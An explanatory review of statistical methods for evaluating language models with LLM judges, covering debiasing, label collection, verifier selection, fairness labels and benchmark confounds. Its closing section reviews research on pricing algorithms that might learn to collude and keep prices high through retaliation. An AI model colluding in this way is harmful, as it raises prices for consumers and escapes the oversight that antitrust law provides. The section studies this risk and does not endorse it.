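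Changing the estimator helps less when there are many labels. Chen and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood without such constraints is then exactly as precise as PPI with the best weight, which fits Theorem 5. They are a little more cautious in a summary for ICML 2026, where they describe PPI as "often, though not always, more reliable" than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for the same number of labels. Using raw judge scores without any correction remains the worst option. On the votes between Claude and Qwen3-235B, the 90% intervals from raw scores missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

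### Borrowing labels from other tasks and models

Evaluators often have labels from earlier evaluations. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use such labels in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* to learn how judge scores translate into human labels. They fit a rising curve to the labels from all other tasks, apply it to the judge scores on the new task, and correct the result with the new task's own labels. This correction keeps the estimate valid even if the tasks are unrelated.

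They tested this on answers that 12 language models gave to questions about the 2024 US presidential election. Human annotators rated how much an answer changed when the model received information about the user, and GPT-5-mini served as the judge. Borrowing labels made the confidence intervals substantially narrower when labels were scarce.

However, Emmenegger and colleagues also proved that, with many labels, borrowing improves on weighted PPI only if the relation between judge scores and labels is curved, because the weight λ already makes any straight-line adjustment. A yes/no judge score has only two values, so its relation to the labels is always a straight line, and this kind of borrowing cannot raise τ in large samples. Borrowing can help with graded scores, but the limit in Theorem 10 already allows for the best possible recalibration, so it still holds for yes/no labels at the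 frontier.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined methods that run a new model on a few benchmark items and use older models' results to predict its full score. These methods are meant to save computing time (one 176-billion-parameter model needed 4,200 GPU hours for the HELM benchmark), but the statistical problem is similar. The researchers tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models, and allowed 50 items per new model.

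Prediction worked well when the new models were a random quarter of all the models. The simplest learning method picks 50 items at random and fits a regression from older models' results on those items to their full scores. It reduced the average error by 37% compared with the plain average of 50 random items. The plain average's error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so it would need roughly 2.5 times as many items to match the regression. Using the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction only to 42%, so choosing items carefully mattered little.

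The researchers then treated the best models as new and the weaker ones as old, as happens when a developer releases a better model. Most methods no longer beat the plain average. These methods rely on a new model resembling the old ones, and their error grew as the resemblance fell.

One method beat the plain average in both settings. It uses the older models' results to predict whether the new model will get each item right, and corrects these predictions with the 50 known results. This is in effect PPI with the older models as the judge. Its gains were modest, and they shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by more. Theorem 5 does not cover most of the other methods because they are biased, but this did not help them with better models, where a developer would need them most.

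### A procedure for each new model

An evaluator can find out what a judge is worth before paying for a full set of labels:

1. **Label a pilot sample.** Choose outputs of the new model at random and collect both a ground-truth label and a judge score for each. A few hundred is a reasonable start. The evalstats software that Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduced reports no statistics below 15 labels. The pilot labels also count towards the final estimate.

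2. **Estimate ρ² with its uncertainty.** Take the judge from the previous section's running example, with a true ρ² of 0.175. A typical pilot of 200 labels gives a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.35, and one of 1,000 labels narrows it to between 0.12 and 0.24. The agreement rate from the same pilot shows whether the frontier condition holds.

3. **Compute τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²) at both ends of the interval.** With 200 labels, the range is 1.07 to 1.53. This is enough to rule out a large saving, but not to tell a negligible one from a useful one.

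4. **Compare costs.** Let r be the price of a judge score, including the extra output it needs, divided by the price of a label. With the best mix of the two, the cost of reaching a given precision is (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r)² times the cost with labels alone. If a label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge score, the example judge cuts the bill by 15%, with about 14 further judge scores per labelled output. If a label costs less than about 21 times as much, the judge saves nothing. Arawjo's rule of thumb is simpler: a judge is worthwhile from a ρ² of 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. That rule would reject the example judge, which seems too strict when labels are very expensive.

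5. **Repeat this for every new model.** Because a judge's error rates change with the evaluated model, a τ from last year's model is at best a guess about this year's.

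## Dorner's work on label collection, verifiers, fairness and governance

Debiasing a judge requires ground-truth labels, which are often noisy. Many test sets rely on crowdworkers instead of experts, with several workers labelling each item and the majority vote deciding the label. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) showed that collecting several labels per item usually wastes money when the aim is to find the better of two yes/no classifiers. With a fixed number of labels, it is better to label as many different items as possible, once each.

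### One label on each of many items

Suppose two classifiers are right on 75% and 80% of items, each crowdworker label is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. Label errors, like a judge's errors, shrink the expected measured gap between the classifiers. Here it is 2a − 1 times the true gap, where a is the probability that a label is right. Taking the majority of three labels per item raises a from 0.80 to 0.896, but the same number of labels then covers only a third as many items. With 1,500 labels, collecting one label per item and collecting three compare as follows.

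| Labels per item | Items | Expected measured gap | Standard error | Chance that the better classifier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points | 97% |
| 3 | 500 | 4.0 points | 2.6 points | 93% |

The single-label design is better for any a above one half. Tripling the number of items divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, while a majority vote over three labels multiplies the measured gap by 1 + 2a(1 − a), which is at most 1.5. With more items, the classifiers also disagree on more of them, and only those items help determine which classifier is better. In the example, they disagree on about 525 of 1,500 items, compared with 175 of 500.

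To turn this into a proof, Dorner and Hardt needed the probability of picking the wrong classifier. They used Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which this probability falls as the test grows. The usual tool, Hoeffding's inequality, gives only an upper bound, and comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which probability is lower. Let x be the chance that an item's label favours the better classifier, y the chance that it favours the worse one, and z the chance that the two classifiers agree. With n items, the probability of a wrong choice shrinks roughly like (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ. In the example, 2√(xy) + z is 0.9987 for single labels and 0.9978 for majorities of three, but each majority uses three labels, so the three-label design needs about 1.7 times as many labels for the same certainty.

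The difference grows when there are more classifiers to compare. Suppose the best one is 85% accurate, the others are at most 75% accurate, and labels are right 75% of the time. With 1,500 labels, one per item, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the best of 17 classifiers comes first. With three labels per item, it guarantees this for only 3 classifiers.

The theorem covers large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it holds for budgets of any size, and a numerical search over more than four billion parameter combinations supported this. It requires labels to be right more often than wrong. Labels also must not favour the worse classifier, which means they have to be at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. This second condition can fail if the worse classifier trained on part of the test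 set and learned its label errors. More single labels can then make the wrong answer more certain, while majority votes may correct it. The theorem also excludes cases where voting improves labels mainly on items that favour the better classifier.

Several labels per item can also help if unlabelled items are expensive, or if the evaluator needs to know classifiers' accuracy and not just their ranking. If each item has one label that is right 80% of the time, and label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, a classifier with 80% accuracy appears to have 68%, however many items there are. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting multiple labels per item on a small first sample to find out whether the task instructions are ambiguous.

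An LLM judge can easily violate these conditions, as the one in Proposition 1 does. The result is about how to spend money on noisy human labels, and it doesn't justify replacing trusted labels with a larger number of judge scores.

### Judges that choose between answers

A judge can also help a model answer better, by selecting among several answers to the same question. In this role it is usually called a verifier. Spending more computing power on answering is known as test-time scaling, and Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analysed two simple ways of doing it:

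- **Best-of-N:** the model produces N answers, the judge scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the final answer.
- **Rejection sampling:** the model produces one answer at a time until the judge score reaches a fixed threshold.

For a given question, each threshold has a true positive rate p and a false positive rate f, the share of bad answers that pass (f = 1 − q). A stricter threshold lowers both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots p against f for all thresholds, from (0, 0), where nothing passes, to (1, 1), where everything does.

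If a share b of the model's answers to the question are good, rejection sampling gives

accuracy = b × p / [b × p + (1 − b) × f]

average number of answers needed = 1 / [b × p + (1 − b) × f]

The judge enters these formulas only through p and f, so two judges with the same ROC curve give the same results, however different they are otherwise. The curve also determines the accuracy of best-of-N, because only the order of the scores matters there. A bad answer wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower. If the bad answer sits at the point (f, p) on the curve, each of the others scores lower with probability

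ψ(f) = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − p)

Averaging over all positions of the bad answer gives

accuracy = 1 − (1 − b) × N × ∫ ψ(f)^(N−1) df, with f running from 0 to 1

A judge that saves few labels can still be good at selecting answers. The judge in the debiasing section's running example has p = 0.87 and q = 0.67. If the same rates hold on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, rejection sampling raises its accuracy to 96%, which removes about 60% of the errors, and takes 1.2 answers on average. Selection works as long as the judge accepts bad answers at a lower rate than good ones, whereas an evaluator has to know how many bad answers it accepts.

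Small trials do not show how far selection can go, though, because two judges with the same results at a moderate threshold can differ at a stricter one. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and at a moderate threshold both judges pass 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. Rejection sampling with either judge then reaches 80% accuracy, using two answers on average. At a stricter threshold, the first judge passes 40% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, so accuracy stays at 80%. The second passes 40% and 2%, which raises accuracy to 95%, using 4.8 answers on average.

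The early gains depend on the top right of the ROC curve, where the judge rejects only the worst answers, and the eventual accuracy depends on the bottom left, where only the highest-scoring answers pass. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, both methods approach an accuracy of s × b / (s × b + 1 − b). They reach 100% only if the slope is infinite or if some good answers score above every bad one. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any results at low compute are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. If the curve is concave, meaning it gets steadily flatter from left to right, more compute cannot lower accuracy, but accuracy may still either stop improving or rise all the way to 100%.

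When the curve is concave, rejection sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of answers. It stops once an answer is good enough, while best-of-N always produces N answers. If straight lines connect the points of the two judges above, best-of-2 reaches only 65% and 67%, compared with 80% for rejection sampling. However, rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and the user can control the number of answers only indirectly, through the threshold.

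The researchers tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models, using the average of five ratings from 0 to 10 as the judge score in most tests. For a few individual questions they sampled 1,000 answers each, and the accuracies predicted from the ROC curves closely matched the simulated ones. They then ran rejection sampling and best-of-N on the full test sets of GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MATH500 (harder ones). Qwen3-1.7B answered the questions, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as judges. On both benchmarks, rejection sampling was more accurate for the same number of answers, but best-of-N caught up as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two judges gave the same accuracy at low compute but noticeably different accuracy at higher compute, so a small trial would not have shown the difference between them.

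These are small models on mathematics problems. The theorems apply to one question at a time, so they don't prove the results on whole benchmarks, which are empirical. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds the generator's coverage to the ROC curve and uses both to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible policy. Dorner and colleagues also connect their result to reinforcement learning. If the reward is a judge's pass or fail, and the penalty for departing from the original model goes to zero, the best policy produces the same answers as rejection sampling. They suggest that the same ceiling might apply to models trained against an imperfect judge.

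### Whose labels count

Unlike answers to mathematics problems, many labels are opinions, such as whether a content filter treats two comments fairly. Individual fairness requires similar inputs to receive similar treatment, so a filter should not delete a comment about one religion while keeping the same comment about another. Deciding which comments are similar is the hard part, because swapping words can change the meaning. Replacing "old" with "gay" in a complaint about a film, for example, turns a harmless comment into an insult.

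Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked people when treating two similar comments differently would be unfair. They created 100,000 candidate pairs from online comments by swapping words, by training a model to change the group mentioned, and by asking GPT-3 to do so. Nine crowdworkers judged each of 720 such pairs. Depending on the method, crowdworkers answered that different treatment would be unfair 83 to 86% of the time. Taking the majority vote hid much of the disagreement, giving that verdict for 94 to 98% of pairs.

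They also trained a classifier on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict these verdicts. At the setting with the best balanced accuracy, it was right on 78.3% of test pairs, slightly less than the 78.8% from always answering "treat alike". Its balanced accuracy was 66.7%, against 50% for the constant answer. Most training pairs had a single label, but the researchers collected two more for 500 pairs that were especially likely to be mislabelled, and the majority label differed from the first in 47% of them. This doesn't contradict *Don't Label Twice*, which is about comparing finished classifiers on random items, because the researchers were training a classifier and chose pairs whose labels looked suspicious.

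Training a toxicity filter on the full set of pairs raised the share of human-approved pairs that it treated alike from 82.1% to 96.5%, but lowered its balanced accuracy on toxicity from 88.2% to 85.9%. A long list of word swaps already raised the share treated alike to 95.8%, so most of the gain did not require the more elaborate pairs. Dorner and colleagues warned against using the labels directly to evaluate fairness in high-stakes applications, because the workers disagreed a lot, were mostly from the US, and were neither legal experts nor the people directly affected.

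Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, examined how answers differ between groups of annotators. They removed poor-quality pairs, kept the 1,500 with the most disagreement, and recruited 1,000 annotators, half on MTurk and half on Prolific. Each annotator judged 20 pairs, giving their own opinion and guessing what the average American would say. Each pair had at least 10 annotators. The table shows each group's odds of accepting different treatment relative to a comparison group. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

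| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| White | Non-White | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| High school | Bachelor's degree | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 | 1.25* |

Most of these differences are modest. If 30% of younger annotators accepted different treatment, an odds ratio of 0.85 would mean that about 27% of older annotators did. The paper's text describes the age difference the other way round, but its odds ratios imply this direction. The differences were generally clearer in annotators' guesses about other people than in their own opinions. The pairs were chosen for being contentious, so ordinary comments should produce less disagreement.

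Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on the guesses of each group. A classifier did not usually do best on the group that had supplied its training labels. The one trained on under-38s had a balanced accuracy of 60.5% on under-38s' labels and 62.9% on older annotators' labels. Giving every group's classifier an equal vote worked better than training a single classifier on all labels. It was significantly more accurate for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White annotators as a whole, but did not improve for under-38s.

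For tasks of this kind, debiasing an LLM judge moves its scores towards the opinions of the people who supplied the labels. The same judge would have a different bias and τ with other annotators. More labels reduce random error, but the evaluator still has to decide whose opinion the true score should represent.

### Reading reported progress

Even with a reliable answer key, a model can score higher on a benchmark without being better in general. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that training on benchmark-specific data could apparently explain all of the recent gains that didn't come from more computing power. Developers let the model practise the kind of task in the benchmark, rather than the leaked test questions themselves. This is legitimate but makes comparisons misleading, because a new model that outscores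 an older one with the same computing power may simply have practised more. A fairer comparison would give both models the same practice first. The study covers models released before 2025, so it doesn't show how much of the progress since then has the same explanation.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021), a research agenda, also lists the quality of performance measures among its top priorities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Of 32 invited experts, 15 took part, and 12 of them rated the proposed questions and methods for importance and feasibility. Other priorities were how to check forecasts that have only partly come due and how to make forecasts useful for decisions. The experts considered statistical methods more promising than expert judgement,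 but saw value in combining the two. Because only 12 people rated the topics, the exact order of priorities is not very reliable.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date that AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It is hard to tell from separate surveys whether individual experts changed their minds or different experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel repeatedly, which makes it possible to track how each expert's forecasts change.

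### Pricing algorithms and collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) reviewed the concern that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms using them. If each algorithm learns that the other will retaliate against a price cut, neither has a reason to make one. This would be hard to address under US antitrust law, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement, usually from explicit communication. Retaliation is not clear evidence either, since a firm that lowers its price after a rival's cut may just be competing to maximise its own short-term profit. Dorner considers it stronger evidence of collusion if the firm cuts its price even further, sacrificing short-term profit to deter the rival.

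Dorner argued that lawyers and economists often overestimated how easily learning algorithms could collude. The simulations behind this view used simple markets, without many of the problems algorithms would face in real ones. To cooperate, algorithms also have to understand each other, communicate and make credible commitments, which were all open research problems. Dorner concluded that it was probably too early to change antitrust law for self-learning algorithms, but saw no fundamental barrier to such collusion and recommended looking for early warning signs.

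That was a judgement about the algorithms of 2021, and researchers were slow to test newer ones. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most studies still used tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores the estimated value of each action in a table. In many of these studies, the researchers argue that if simple algorithms can learn to collude, complex ones pose an even greater risk. Dorner's point about simple markets is a reason to doubt that inference, but it doesn't show that more capable algorithms would fail to collude.

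Dorner was more concerned about hub-and-spoke arrangements, in which competing firms coordinate through a central pricing algorithm. These might already have justified legislation in 2021, since they don't require algorithms to learn cooperation by themselves.
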